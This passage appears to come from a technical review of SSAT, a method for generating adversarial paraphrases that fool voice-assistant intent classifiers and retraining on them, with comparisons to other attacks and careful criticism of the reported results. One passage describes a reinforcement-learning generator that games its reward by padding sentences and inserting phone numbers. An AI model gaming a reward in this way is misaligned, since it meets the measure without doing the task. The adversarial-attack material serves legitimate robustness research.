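According to the paper's summary, flips fell by about 58% and the improvement extends to unseen styles, but the detailed results are more mixed. Pinneri and Louizos tested the models on paraphrases in the style of Shakespeare, legal documents, melodrama and pirates, none of which had appeared in training. Of the 18 flip rates (six models with three confidence groups each), 14 fell and 4 rose. Three of the four increases were for answers that the models confidently rated safe. For the larger Granite Guardian, the flip rate for these answers rose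 from 18.9% to 26.9%.

Ordinary paraphrases show a similar pattern when the answers are divided at a score of 0.5. Flips fell for all six models among answers rated unsafe, but rose for five of the six among answers rated safe. The larger LLaMA Guard's flip rate among answers rated safe rose from 0.54% to 1.59%.

The 58% figure gives the three confidence groups equal weight, although they seem to differ greatly in size. One model's flip rate of 0.06% in the safe group is possible only if that group has more than 1,500 answers. A rate of 35.71% in the unsafe group may mean 5 answers out of 14. The total number of answers that flip may therefore have fallen by much less than 58%, and for some models it may have risen.

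#### Applying this to intents

The skew-aware target doesn't transfer easily to SSAT's pairs. It needs several paraphrases to measure skew, and a pair has only two texts. It also relies on a scale from unsafe to safe, where a cautious choice makes sense. Intents have no such order, so neither HomeAutomation nor Wikipedia is the cautious answer. An operator would have to use something like the mean, which lowered accuracy for the guard models, or use labelled examples to move each pair's predictions towards the right intent.

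Training on false paraphrases could also make the classifier worse on other requests. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) reports that consistency training on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety rules) also reduced sycophancy (going along with a user's mistaken claims) in the large language model Gemma 3 27B, from 1.00 to 0.42 on one measure. But training on one kind of case could make the model worse on another if the two required opposite behaviour. Similarly, if a paraphrase detector wrongly accepts "play music" and "don't play music" as paraphrases, training an intent classifier to treat them alike could teach it to ignore "don't" in other requests too.

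## Training a generator on the pairs

Mining only finds errors in phrasings that users have already produced. If nobody has said "add this tune to my blues playlist", the search can't return it, even if the classifier would get it wrong. SSAT therefore uses the mined pairs to train a generator, a model that takes an utterance and writes variants of it. An operator can run the generator on any labelled utterance, including one with no close neighbour in the traffic.

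A generator may also carry a weakness over from one kind of request to another. Suppose several mined pairs have "song" in one utterance and "tune" in the other. A model trained on these pairs may learn to make the same swap in requests about playlists, even if no user in the sample made it there.

### What generated requests add to real ones

Cho, Xie and Campbell (2019), in *Paraphrase Generation for Semi-Supervised Learning in NLU*, measured how much generated requests and live traffic each helped when Amazon Alexa gained a new function. They studied five functions, including announcements, donations and playlists. They trained their generator on about 1 million pairs of assistant requests and 10 million pairs of general English sentences. The generator produced 50 paraphrases of each input, and the researchers kept those that the assistant's existing model interpreted with a confidence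 above 0.9.

They report that generation cut errors by up to 19% before launch, when the assistant had only synthetic training data for the function, and by up to 35% after launch, when it also had annotated user requests. Because these figures come from different stages of development, the gap between them doesn't measure what live traffic adds. The table compares the methods at the same stage, with all the annotated requests included. It shows the relative change in an error rate that covers both intents and slots.

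| Function | Generated requests added | Unlabelled traffic added | Both added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcements | −22.71% | −17.73% | −35.73% |
| Quotes | −5.01% | −18.45% | −22.19% |
| Playlists | −0.61% | −15.45% | −15.68% |
| Donations | −13.52% | −12.78% | −29.92% |
| Chat | −16.76% | −24.39% | −35.27% |

Adding traffic to generation improved the result for every function, by 13 to 19 percentage points. Adding generation to traffic helped less consistently, with gains of 18 points for announcements and 17 for donations, but only 4 for quotes and almost nothing for playlists. Before launch, only 8.5% of the generated playlist requests had passed the confidence check, compared with 22% to 41% for the other functions. Some of the pre-launch gain came from having more data of any kind. For playlists and donations, repeating the existing synthetic requests reduced errors more than adding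 paraphrases did.

These results support generating requests in general, but they are weaker evidence for generating adversarial ones. Cho and colleagues kept paraphrases that the model was confident about, whereas SSAT keeps those that change the model's prediction. Cho and colleagues' check removed "Put on a dance pop song from the nineties", which omitted the request to add the song to a playlist. An accurate classifier would give a variant like this a different label, so in SSAT only the paraphrase detector could reject it.

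### How SSAT trains and runs the generator

Le and colleagues start with T5, which has already learned to turn one text into another, and fine-tune it on the pairs that passed the detector. One utterance of a pair, u, is the input, and the other, v, is the output that the model should learn to write. Fine-tuning of this kind normally minimises

loss = −[log p(v₁ | u) + log p(v₂ | u, v₁) + log p(v₃ | u, v₁, v₂) + …]

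where v₁, v₂ and so on are the words or word fragments of v. The loss falls as the model gives a higher probability to each word of v, given u and the words before it. The target model does not appear in this formula. T5 learns to imitate the mined pairs and gets no feedback on whether its own variants fool the classifier.

The direction of each pair matters. Training T5 to turn "Turn off the TV" into "Please turn off the TV now" teaches it to produce a phrasing that the classifier gets wrong. Reversing the pair would teach it to turn a misclassified phrasing into a correctly classified one. SSAT doesn't identify which prediction in a pair is wrong, so it can't be used to select the useful direction, and Le and colleagues don't say which direction they used. An operator who has labelled the mined pairs could train only on those that go from a correctly classified utterance to a misclassified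 one.

#### How many pairs the generator needs

Le and colleagues don't report how many pairs they trained on, but *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it* (Sinha, Balashankar and colleagues, 2023) gives some idea of how many might be enough. Sinha and colleagues trained T5 on sentences people had written to fool a classifier, then retrained the classifier on T5's imitations. The classifier's task was to decide whether one statement follows from another. A generator trained on 1,024 human examples improved the classifier's accuracy on two later rounds of human attacks, but generators trained on 100 or 200 gave no clear benefit. Short requests to an assistant may need fewer examples, though mined pairs are noisier than attacks people wrote deliberately.

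#### From one utterance to one variant

To attack a labelled utterance x, SSAT generates many candidates with beam search, which builds several sentences at once, one word at a time, and keeps the highest-scoring partial sentences at each step. For example, it can keep both "add this song" and "add this tune", even if "song" is the more probable word. Le and colleagues report using cosine similarity to the input as a heuristic in the search, but they don't explain how they combined it with the model's probabilities.

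SSAT then filters the candidates and picks one:

1. The target model classifies each candidate, and SSAT keeps those whose intent differs from that of x.
2. The paraphrase detector checks each remaining candidate against x, and SSAT keeps those it accepts.
3. SSAT returns the candidate with the highest cosine similarity to x.

The last step favours cautious rewording. It also favours candidates that change only a number or a name, since such changes barely alter the embedding. Suppose the original is "rate this textbook a zero" and the detector accepts both "give this textbook a three" and a freer but faithful rewording. The cosine score may well be higher for the candidate with the wrong rating.

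For "add this song to blues roots", the candidates include "play music from the playlist late night blues" and "add this tune to my blues playlist". SSAT returns the second, which is a reasonable adversarial example apart from the changed playlist name, because the user still wants to add a song but the classifier labels the request PlayMusic.

The first candidate is more worrying. It is a request to play music, so PlayMusic is the right label and the classifier made no mistake, but Le and colleagues list it among the "successful candidates". If "successful" means that the candidate passed the detector, the detector accepted two requests with different intents, which its training was supposed to prevent. If it means only that the prediction changed, the example still shows T5 turning a request to add a song into a request to play one. T5 may have learned to do this from false pairs that the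 detector let through.

### Comparison with four word-editing methods

Le and colleagues compared SSAT with DeepWordBug, BAE, TextBugger and TextFooler on all four data sets. The first number in each cell of the table is the success rate, the percentage of correctly classified utterances for which a method found a variant that changed the prediction. The second is the paraphrase-constrained success rate, which counts a variant only if the detector accepts it with at least 95% confidence.

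| Method | German | French | SNIPS | MASSIVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | 92.38 / 27.59 | 94.17 / 30.48 | 57.98 / 49.14 | 70.07 / 69.48 |
| BAE | 66.93 / 14.60 | 78.35 / 28.23 | 51.10 / 46.85 | 67.32 / 66.79 |
| TextBugger | 64.14 / 27.25 | 38.45 / 21.59 | 22.59 / 11.14 | 48.52 / 48.20 |
| TextFooler | 43.44 / 9.88 | 70.54 / 25.18 | 73.94 / 65.71 | 18.09 / 18.03 |
| SSAT | 61.93 / 46.69 | 86.37 / 45.12 | 90.42 / 12.00 | 84.73 / 84.08 |

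SSAT had the highest constrained rate on German, French and MASSIVE. The German and French results matter most because only those data sets contain real traffic. On German, DeepWordBug changed the prediction far more often than SSAT, but the detector accepted only 30% of its successful variants, compared with 75% of SSAT's.

#### The result on SNIPS

On SNIPS, SSAT's constrained rate is 12%, far below TextFooler's 65.71% and barely above TextBugger's 11.14%. Le and colleagues write that SSAT outperforms the other methods under the paraphrase constraint but don't mention this exception.

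SSAT changed the prediction for 90% of the SNIPS utterances, but the detector rejected 87% of those variants. A generator that often changes what the user is asking for would produce this pattern. A good classifier gives the new request a new label, which counts as a success, and a good detector then rejects the pair. The SNIPS generator may have had too few genuine pairs to learn from. The target model probably made at most 1,100 errors on the simulated traffic, and not every misclassified utterance has a paraphrase in the data, so false pairs could have outnumbered genuine ones.

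This explanation is a guess, and a few hundred human judgements of the SNIPS variants could test it. SNIPS is public, so outsiders could also repeat the experiment.

#### The result on MASSIVE

SSAT's best constrained rate, 84.08% on MASSIVE, is hard to interpret for a different reason. The detector accepted more than 99% of the successful variants from every method, so the constraint had almost no effect. These variants include DeepWordBug's misspellings and BAE's substitutions, which often reversed or lost the meaning in other studies. Five such different methods are very unlikely to have all preserved the meaning almost perfectly, so the detector was probably too lenient on this data set. The MASSIVE result shows that SSAT often changes predictions, but it is very little evidence of whether SSAT's variants are paraphrases.

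#### How hard each method searched

A method that tries more candidates will usually succeed more often. If each candidate had an independent 5% chance of success, at least one of 10 candidates would succeed for about 40% of inputs, and at least one of 48 for about 91%. Le and colleagues don't report how many candidates SSAT tried for each utterance, or how many times each method queried the classifier.

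The methods also use the detector differently. SSAT, as Le and colleagues describe it, can skip a candidate that the detector rejects and return another. The four word-editing methods stop at the first variant that changes the prediction, and they seem to have had no way to try another if the detector rejected it.

*A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* gives a fairer comparison for another T5 generator, because it builds the same constraints into every attack's search and counts the queries. On short extracts from film reviews, the generator succeeded for 85.5% of inputs with 48 queries each, while TextFooler succeeded for 67.7% with an average of 52. The most exhaustive word-editing search reached 93.9% but needed 976 queries. The counts leave out the queries made while training the generator, which could be numerous, though an operator makes them only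 once. A trained generator can therefore beat word editing with a similar number of queries per input, which makes SSAT's German and French results more believable.

#### Fluency and similarity to the traffic

Le and colleagues also measured how natural the variants were. Perplexity is a measure of how well a language model predicts a text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁))

Here N is the number of words or word fragments. A perplexity of 100 means that the model's predictions were on average as uncertain as a choice among 100 equally likely words, so lower numbers suggest more ordinary text. For grammar, the researchers counted the problems that LanguageTool, an automatic grammar checker, found in each variant. They report no grammar results for MASSIVE.

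| Measure | DeepWordBug | BAE | TextBugger | TextFooler | SSAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, German | 1,705 | 759 | 1,239 | 857 | 498 |
| Perplexity, French | 7,087 | 2,744 | 2,821 | 4,323 | 1,712 |
| Perplexity, SNIPS | 294 | 83 | 139 | 160 | 6.3 |
| Perplexity, MASSIVE | 958 | 794 | 980 | 873 | 678 |
| Grammar problems, German | 2.80 | 2.215 | 2.88 | 2.53 | 2.21 |
| Grammar problems, French | 2.50 | 1.75 | 2.38 | 2.17 | 1.65 |
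| Grammar problems, SNIPS | 3.67 | 1.84 | 2.88 | 2.30 | 1.57 |

SSAT has the best score in every row, though its lead over BAE in grammar is tiny for German and small for French. The absolute numbers are hard to interpret because Le and colleagues give no scores for the original utterances. A grammar checker may flag missing capitals and full stops, which transcribed speech often lacks, so good requests might also average one or two problems.

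The SNIPS perplexity of 6.3 is suspiciously low. The SNIPS requests are full of song titles and artists' names that a language model can't easily predict, and even BAE, which changes only a few words, scored 83. The variants may be repetitive, which lowers perplexity because a model can easily predict a phrase it has already seen, or they may be generic text with the names removed. Either problem would fit with the detector rejecting so many of the SNIPS variants. The calculation could also be wrong.

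For MASSIVE, Le and colleagues compared the variants with the unlabelled traffic using tf-idf. This method represents a text by its words and gives each word w the weight

weight(w) = count of w in the text × log(number of texts / number of texts containing w)

so that rare words count for more than common ones. SSAT's variants had a cosine similarity of 0.523 to the traffic. BAE's had 0.171, DeepWordBug's 0.155, TextBugger's 0.152 and TextFooler's 0.057.

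A high score is unsurprising, because SSAT's generator learned from that same traffic. A generator that simply copied its training utterances would score even higher. Sinha and colleagues found that one of their generators often reproduced exact phrases from its training examples. Copying would do no harm in itself, since real requests are already natural, but an operator could then use the mined requests directly, without training T5. Counting how many variants already occur in the traffic would show how much the generator adds.

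None of these measures shows that a set of variants will help repair a classifier. Sinha and colleagues found that neither a higher success rate nor closer resemblance to real attacks predicted which generated examples would help most in retraining.

### The detector as both filter and judge

SSAT uses the same detector to choose the generator's training pairs and to score its output. This gives it an advantage in the constrained success rate over the other four methods, which did not learn from pairs the detector had accepted. If the detector tends to miss changed numbers, the training data will include pairs with changed numbers. The generator will then learn to change numbers, and the detector will miss those changes again when it scores the output.

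An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose methods A and B each produce 1,000 variants that change the prediction, and 400 from each are true paraphrases. The detector accepts 90% of the true paraphrases, or 360 per method. The other 600 variants from method A are garbled sentences, and the detector accepts 10% of them. The other 600 from method B contain a wrong name or number, and the detector accepts 70% of them. Method A has 420 accepted variants and method B has 780, although both produced 400 true paraphrases.

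The bias can't explain the whole comparison, because it should also have helped SSAT on SNIPS, where SSAT did badly. But on German and French, there is no way to tell how much of SSAT's lead comes from better paraphrases and how much from the generator having learned what the detector accepts.

Automatic scores and human judgement can differ widely. In *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, the variants from a T5 paraphraser trained to fool the classifier all passed automatic checks on meaning, contradiction and grammar, but only 59% kept their correct label. Before that training, the paraphraser preserved the label in every sampled case but fooled the classifier only about an eighth as often.

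Le and colleagues could have reduced the problem by training a second detector on different labelled requests and using it only for scoring. Human judgements of a few hundred variants from each method would have been better, because two detectors trained on similar data may make the same mistakes.

### Steering the generator towards errors

SSAT generates variants first and checks afterwards whether they fool the classifier. It seems wasteful not to use information about the classifier during generation, and Le and colleagues tried to do so with integrated gradients. This method estimates how much each word contributes to a prediction. It moves gradually from a neutral input x′, such as a blank text, to the real input x, and adds up the effect of each word's vector along the way:

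IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In this formula, F is the model's output for the predicted class and α runs from 0 (the neutral input) to 1 (the real one). The contributions add up to the difference between F for the real input and F for the neutral one. If the probability of PlayMusic is 5% for the blank text and 95% for "play some jazz", the contributions might be 0.60 for "play", 0 for "some" and 0.30 for "jazz".

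Le and colleagues used these scores to re-rank candidates for the next word at each step of the beam search, favouring words that should push the classifier towards a different intent. Results on the German data were worse on every measure.

| German assistant | Ordinary beam search | With integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 61.93% | 51.1% |
| Paraphrase-constrained success rate | 46.69% | 22.8% |
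| Perplexity | 498.25 | 618.9 |
| Grammar problems | 2.21 | 2.22 |

They suggest that beam search is sensitive to re-ranking, and that a gradient, which describes the effect of a tiny change to a word's vector, is a poor guide to the effect of replacing the whole word. The constrained rate may also have fallen sharply because steering the generator away from the words that contribute most to an intent is likely to change what the user is asking for. Those words are usually the ones that express the intent, such as "play" in a music request. The share of successful variants that the detector accepted fell from 75% to 45%, which fits this explanation.

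#### Rewarding the generator for errors

Reinforcement learning gives a generator feedback on complete sentences. The generator writes a variant, a formula scores it, and training makes high-scoring variants more probable. The T5 generator in *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* learned in this way, with the reward

r = max(0, min(α, η × δ × V))

V is the drop in the classifier's confidence in the correct class, η scales the reward and α caps it. δ is 1 if the variant passes all the automatic checks and 0 otherwise. A separate penalty for moving too far from the original paraphraser is meant to keep the generator's output recognisable as English.

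This training raised the success rate on film reviews from 14.5% to 85.5% with beam search, and on financial news from 11.3% to 88.1%. The generator also earned rewards without paraphrasing, by padding sentences with "and and and", inserting phone numbers, and adding "nonetheless" to soften a negative review. The researchers blocked some of these tricks with extra rules, including a ban on new phrases such as "however" at the start or end of a sentence, but did not block others.

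A third test, on a data set of questions, shows how such a generator can change a text's meaning. The classifier had to predict what type of answer a question calls for. The generator changed "Where does one find Rider College?" to "How does one find Rider College?", which the researchers present as an example of keeping the meaning. But a "where" question asks for a place, while a "how" question may ask for directions or a method. The correct label has arguably changed, although the classifier's answer, "abbreviation", is wrong for both questions.

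Kassem and Saad (2024), in *Finding a Needle in the Adversarial Haystack*, used a similar method called TPRL (Targeted Paraphrasing via RL) and cite SSAT as earlier work. They combined seven public sets of paraphrases, filtered 560,550 pairs down to 96,073, and fine-tuned FLAN-T5, a later version of T5, on most of them. They then rewarded the generator with

r = 0.5 × (1 − p) + 0.5 × MI

where p is the classifier's probability for the correct class. MI (mutual implication) is the average of two entailment scores, one for each direction between the original and the variant. Kassem and Saad chose it because "I bought an iPad" and "I bought a Laptop" get a high score from a common similarity measure. An assistant has the same difficulty with slot values.

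Because the reward adds its two parts, a variant can fail one and still earn a reward from the other. A variant that reverses the meaning (MI = 0) and completely changes the prediction (p = 0) earns 0.5. An exact copy of an input that the classifier gets right with 95% confidence earns 0.525. Under the earlier reward formula, a variant that fails any check earns nothing. Kassem and Saad compensate by discarding variants with an MI below 0.5 before using them as training data.

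The reward made the variants much harder to classify. Across five classifiers, accuracy was between 35% and 42% on TPRL's variants, compared with 63% to 90% on those from the same paraphraser without reinforcement learning. Some of the apparent errors were correct answers, because the paraphrasing had changed the text's meaning. When three annotators judged film-review variants, 72% of TPRL's kept the original sentiment, compared with 51.5% and 32.2% for two earlier methods that rewrite whole sentences. The sample had only 36 variants from TPRL, so the margin of error on the 72% is about 15 percentage points.

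Reinforcement learning can also fail outright. On a hate-speech data set, one of Kassem and Saad's generators never learned to attack the classifier, and in the study with T5, success rates varied widely between random seeds. SSAT's ordinary fine-tuning is simpler and probably more stable. It also learns from users' own phrasing, while the RL generators began with general paraphrases. An operator could combine the two by first training T5 on mined pairs, then rewarding it for causing classifier errors and penalising it for departing from users' phrasing. Neither study tested this on requests to an assistant.

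#### A different meaning of "adversarial"

*READ* (Sharma, Kumar and Kumar, 2025) also trains a generator on unlabelled text with reinforcement learning, but the goal is to produce text that passes as real. The classifier learns to assign real texts to their usual classes and generated texts to an extra "fake" class. The generator does not have to preserve the meaning of any particular input, and its output needs no label other than "fake".

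The variants would therefore make poor test cases for an intent classifier. The generated question closest to "How do you find the area of a circle?" was "When do you find the area of a circle?", which calls for a different type of answer. READ helps mainly when labels are scarce. With 108 labelled questions in six classes, Sharma and colleagues report a 68% gain in accuracy over ordinary fine-tuning. The gain shrank as they added labels, except in a task with 50 classes, which is closer to the number of intents in an assistant.

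### Retrieving text and editing it

*CORE* (Dixit, Paranjape and colleagues, 2022) also combines retrieval with a generator. Like SSAT, it searches a large body of unlabelled text for material related to a labelled example, but it looks for texts that should have a different label. It uses them to write counterfactuals, which are small edits that change the correct label. For example, a film review might go from "the worst movie I've ever seen" to "the best movie I've ever seen". Training on both versions teaches a classifier which words matter, whereas training on paraphrases teaches it to ignore changes in wording that don't affect the label.

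The retriever learns from triples of texts. For an example q, it has a counterfactual p⁺ that a person wrote and several paraphrases p⁻, and it minimises

loss = −log [e^sim(q, p⁺) / (e^sim(q, p⁺) + Σ e^sim(q, p⁻))]

This moves the counterfactual closer to the original and the paraphrases further away, the opposite of what SSAT requires. For a complaint about a boring sequel, the retriever found "The most delightful trailer ever". CORE then takes the main words from the retrieved texts and prompts GPT-3, a large language model from 2020, to edit the original review using those words.

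Dixit and colleagues added about 1,700 such examples to a set of film reviews and tested the classifier on a contrast set of reviews that people had edited slightly, usually changing the correct label.

| Examples added to the training data | Accuracy on the contrast set |
|---|---|
| None | 81.35% |
| Retrieved texts, without editing | 79.30% |
| GPT-3's edits, without retrieval | 83.40% |
| GPT-3's edits using retrieved words (CORE) | 84.63% |
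| Edits written by people | 86.68% |

Retrieved text lowered accuracy when the researchers used it unedited, but improved the results when they gave it to GPT-3 as source material. A retrieved review may be about another film and differ from the original in dozens of ways, so the classifier can't learn from it which difference changed the label. However, unedited text raised accuracy from 84.63% to 88.30% on SST-2, the set of short film-review excerpts.

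Combining the two steps had a clearer benefit on HANS, which tests whether a model relies on shared words to decide if one sentence follows from another. Accuracy fell from 68.22% to 66.49% with retrieved text alone and to 64.43% with GPT-3 alone, but rose to 72.57% with CORE. GPT-3 alone tended to repeat the same simple changes, such as adding "not", and did so about twice as often as CORE. Replacing the retriever with a tf-idf search cut accuracy on HANS to 60.51%.

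SSAT's pairs should have the same meaning and CORE's should not, so these figures don't prove that SSAT's generator is better than using mined requests directly. They do suggest that an operator could get more varied paraphrases by asking a current language model to rewrite a labelled request grammatically, using words and phrases from similar requests in the traffic. This would not require fine-tuning T5.

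The operator would still have to check the results. When Dixit and colleagues examined 100 generated examples for each of two tasks, about 40% had the wrong label. Newer models make fewer mistakes than GPT-3, but researchers still add checks to generated training data. In *How DDAIR you?* (2026), a language model writes requests for each intent, then rewrites any that a similarity measure places closer to another intent. This keeps ambiguous requests out of the training data. It may also remove some of the unusual but valid phrasings that SSAT is designed to find, because those can also be more similar to the wrong intent.

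## Retraining the classifier on the examples

Each SSAT variant inherits a label from the utterance it came from, so an operator can add it to the training data and train the classifier again. Le and colleagues did this for the German assistant in five steps:

1. They trained the target model on the ordinary training set.
2. They ran SSAT against this model on the utterances in both the training set and the test set.
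3. They added the successful variants of training utterances to the training set. A variant was successful if it changed the prediction and passed the paraphrase detector.
4. They trained the model again on the enlarged set.
5. They scored the old and new models on the ordinary test set and, separately, on the variants of test utterances.

Variants of test utterances have to stay out of the training data, because the new model could otherwise score well by memorising them. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026), a study of text-message spam filters, runs this risk because its training examples are altered versions of 10% of the spam messages in its test set.

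Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, call this one-off procedure adversarial retraining. They distinguish it from continuous adversarial training, in which a program generates new examples against the current model throughout training:

minimise over θ: the average of [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

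Here θ stands for the model's parameters, x is an input with correct label y, and L is the loss, which is high when the model gives y a low probability. The inner step finds the allowed change δ that raises the loss most, and the outer step adjusts θ to lower the loss. The examples therefore change as the model's weaknesses change. Dyrmishi and colleagues cite an estimate that this method takes 8 to 10 times as much computation as ordinary training. Using SSAT this way would mean running T5, the classifier and the paraphrase detector again after every few updates, which may be why Le and colleagues generated their examples only once.

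An operator also has to decide how much weight to give the variants. Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text*, make this choice explicit:

loss = (1 − α) × error on original texts + α × error on adversarial versions

Their classifier looks for harmful instructions hidden in text that AI agents read. Raising α often made the agents considerably safer but moderately worse at their ordinary tasks, and the size of the trade-off varied a lot between applications. In SSAT, α depends on the number of variants. Adding 5,000 variants to 45,000 ordinary utterances gives the variants 10% of the weight. Le and colleagues do not report how many variants they added or whether they tried other proportions.

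### Changing the vectors instead of the words

Le and colleagues compared SSAT with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which comes from research on images. BERT converts each word or word fragment into a vector before processing it. A program can't change a word slightly, but it can change the numbers in the vector slightly. FGSM picks the change as follows:

r = ε × sign(∇ₛL)

In this formula, s is the list of all the numbers that represent the utterance. The gradient ∇ₛL measures how the loss changes as each number increases. The sign function keeps only whether each entry is positive or negative, and ε sets the size of the change r. The model then learns to predict the original label for s + r as well as for s.

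Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, use a version that keeps the direction of the gradient:

r = ε × g / ‖g‖₂, where g = ∇ₛL

If an utterance were represented by only two numbers, with a gradient of (3, 4) and ε = 0.1, FGSM would add (0.1, 0.1) and this version would add (0.06, 0.08). Miyato and colleagues also rescale the word vectors to a standard size. Without that step, the model could learn vectors so large that a change of size ε no longer mattered.

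#### Using unlabelled text

The loss L depends on the correct label, so neither formula works on live traffic. Virtual adversarial training, which Miyato and colleagues also adapted to text, replaces the label with the model's own prediction:

loss = KL(p(s) ‖ p(s + r))

Here r is the small change that makes the two sets of probabilities differ most. The divergence is at its minimum when r is zero, so its gradient there is zero and gives no direction. The program therefore starts from a tiny random change, calculates the gradient there and scales it to length ε. The penalty has the same form as the one in consistency training, except that a nearby vector replaces the paraphrase. An operator could apply this penalty directly to traffic, without a search, a paraphrase detector or a generator.

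Miyato and colleagues tested both methods on LSTM networks, a type of text model that predates BERT. On long film reviews from IMDB, adversarial training cut the error rate from 7.39% to 6.21%, and virtual adversarial training, which also used 50,000 unlabelled reviews, cut it to 5.91%. Random changes to the vectors, with the same unlabelled reviews, cut it only to 6.78%, so choosing a harmful direction matters.

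Virtual adversarial training did worse on short texts. On film-review snippets averaging 20 words, it raised the error rate from 17.9% to 19.1%, while ordinary adversarial training lowered it to 16.8%. Miyato and colleagues suspect that the penalty on unlabelled text outweighed what the model could learn from fewer than 10,000 short labelled examples, so training favoured stable predictions over correct ones. Requests to an assistant are even shorter, and an operator with few labels could have the same problem.

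#### Why FGSM is a weak competitor

A changed vector usually doesn't correspond to any word, so no user could produce it. For this reason, Miyato and colleagues recommend their method only for improving ordinary accuracy, not as a defence against attacks. FGSM trains a model to give the same answer within a small region around each training utterance. "Add this tune to my blues playlist" differs from "add this song to blues roots" in several words and in length, so it probably lies well outside that region.

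A more demanding comparison would have added the same number of ordinary paraphrases, such as back-translations, without checking whether they fooled the classifier. Another would have added the mined requests themselves, after annotators labelled them. Either could have shown whether the generator was worth training and running.

### Results for the German assistant and MASSIVE

The table shows the change in accuracy from the original model. The standard set contains ordinary test utterances, and the adversarial set contains SSAT's variants of them. Le and colleagues give no retraining results for French or SNIPS.

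| Class | FGSM, standard set | FGSM, adversarial set | SSAT, standard set | SSAT, adversarial set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music | 0 | +19 | 0 | +74 |
| Books | −1 | −3 | −1.11 | +61 |
| Calendar | −1 | +6 | −2.13 | +63 |
| Shopping | −1 | +15 | −1.04 | +73 |
| Notification | +7 | −1 | +7.6 | +80 |
| German, overall | −1 | +10 | −1.03 | +70 |
| MASSIVE, overall | 0 | 0 | −1.01 | +25.23 |

SSAT gained at least 61 points on the adversarial set in every class, while FGSM's changes ranged from −3 to +19. On the standard set, the two methods had almost the same effect. Both improved Notification by about 7 points, and since FGSM did so without any new phrasings, SSAT's examples probably didn't cause the improvement. Overall accuracy still fell, so Notification is either a small class or one of many, most of which the table leaves out.

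#### Percentages or percentage points

The caption's description of these figures as relative changes does not fit the adversarial set. According to the text, the original German model scored 15% on that set, and the FGSM model still misclassified 75% of the examples, so it scored 25%.

- If +10 means percentage points, the FGSM model scores 15 + 10 = 25%, which matches the text.
- If +10 means a relative gain, it scores 15 × 1.10 = 16.5% and is fooled by 83.5% of the examples, which does not match.

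If the gain of 70 is in percentage points, retraining on SSAT's variants raises the model's accuracy from 15% to 85%. That corrects 70 of the original model's 85 errors per hundred examples, or 82%. According to the paper's abstract, retraining recovers "up to 70%" of these errors, which taken literally would be a gain of about 60 points and a final accuracy of 75%. The 85% figure fits the rest of the paper better, and the gain is large on either reading. Le and colleagues give no starting accuracy for MASSIVE, so the final accuracy there is unknown.

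The starting figure of 15% is odd. If the adversarial set contained only variants that fooled the original model, that model would score 0%. If it contained one variant of every correctly classified utterance, whether or not it fooled the model, the model would score about 38%, because SSAT's success rate on German was 61.93%. Le and colleagues may have scored a freshly trained copy of the original model, or built the set in some way they do not describe.

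#### The cost on ordinary requests

On the standard set, the German figures do look like relative changes. The figures of −1.11%, −2.13%, −1.04% and −1.03% are exactly what would result if accuracies fell from 90% to 89%, from 94% to 92%, from 96% to 95% and from 97% to 96%. If so, overall accuracy fell from 97% to 96%, and errors rose by a third, from three to four per hundred requests.

This drop could be due to chance. An accuracy of 97% would have a margin of error of about one percentage point on a test set of 1,000 utterances, and Le and colleagues don't report the size of theirs or any repeated runs. But accuracy fell by the same amount on MASSIVE, so retraining may well reduce it slightly.

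Whether retraining is worthwhile depends on how often users say things like SSAT's variants. If the standard set contained no such requests, a 70-point gain on them would outweigh a one-point loss elsewhere once they made up about 1.5% of traffic. But if the standard set is a fair sample of traffic, it already contains unusual phrasings in their natural proportion. The one-point loss would then be the net effect on users, and retraining would have made the assistant slightly worse.

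### Test examples from the same generator

The same T5 model generated both the training variants and the test variants. If it often replaces "song" with "tune", it does so in both sets, and a classifier that learns this substitution will classify many test variants correctly. That helps if users say "tune" too, but the test score would be just as high if no user did.

The test variants were also designed to fool the old model. Le and colleagues did not rerun SSAT on the retrained model, which may have new weaknesses. *Better Robustness by More Coverage* (Si, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) found that retraining BERT on the same data with a new random seed raised its accuracy on old TextFooler examples from 3% to 77%, though new examples fooled it as easily as before.

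Luck of this kind probably explains little of SSAT's gain. The FGSM model was also retrained, but without SSAT variants, and it gained only 10 points on German and none on MASSIVE. The variants themselves must therefore have improved the classifier. It is unclear whether the classifier learned to handle rephrasing in general or only the rephrasings that this T5 model tends to produce.

#### Retraining when the attack runs again

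Si and colleagues also tested one-off retraining by attacking each retrained model. For a BERT classifier of short film reviews, adding TextFooler examples to the training data raised accuracy under a new TextFooler attack from 3.0% to only 9.0%. The gain was larger for a classifier that sorts news stories into four topics, from 25.5% to 44.6%, though it still got more than half of the stories wrong under attack. That classifier used RoBERTa, a later version of BERT, and topics are closer to intents than film ratings are.

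They improved on this with mixup, which blends pairs of training examples inside the network:

x̂ = λxᵢ + (1 − λ)xⱼ and ŷ = λyᵢ + (1 − λ)yⱼ

With λ = 0.7, mixup would blend a music request and a playlist request into one artificial example, labelled 70% PlayMusic and 30% AddToPlaylist. Attackers can alter a text in far more ways than any training set can include, and blending fills some of the gaps between examples. Combining mixup with the TextFooler examples raised accuracy under attack to 17.4% for film reviews and 56.3% for news. An operator could add mixup to SSAT without generating more variants.

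#### Wrong labels in both sets

Variants that inherit the wrong label affect both training and testing. If "play music from the playlist late night blues" is kept with the label AddToPlaylist, retraining teaches the classifier to misclassify a request to play music. The adversarial test set contains the same kind of mistake, so repeating it raises the classifier's score.

If 20% of the test variants had wrong labels, a perfect classifier would score 80%, and a retrained model could reach 85% only by reproducing some of the wrong labels. The real share is unknown because Le and colleagues did not have people check the labels. Wrong labels could also explain part of the lost accuracy on ordinary requests, and perhaps the smaller gain on MASSIVE, where the detector accepted almost every variant from every method.

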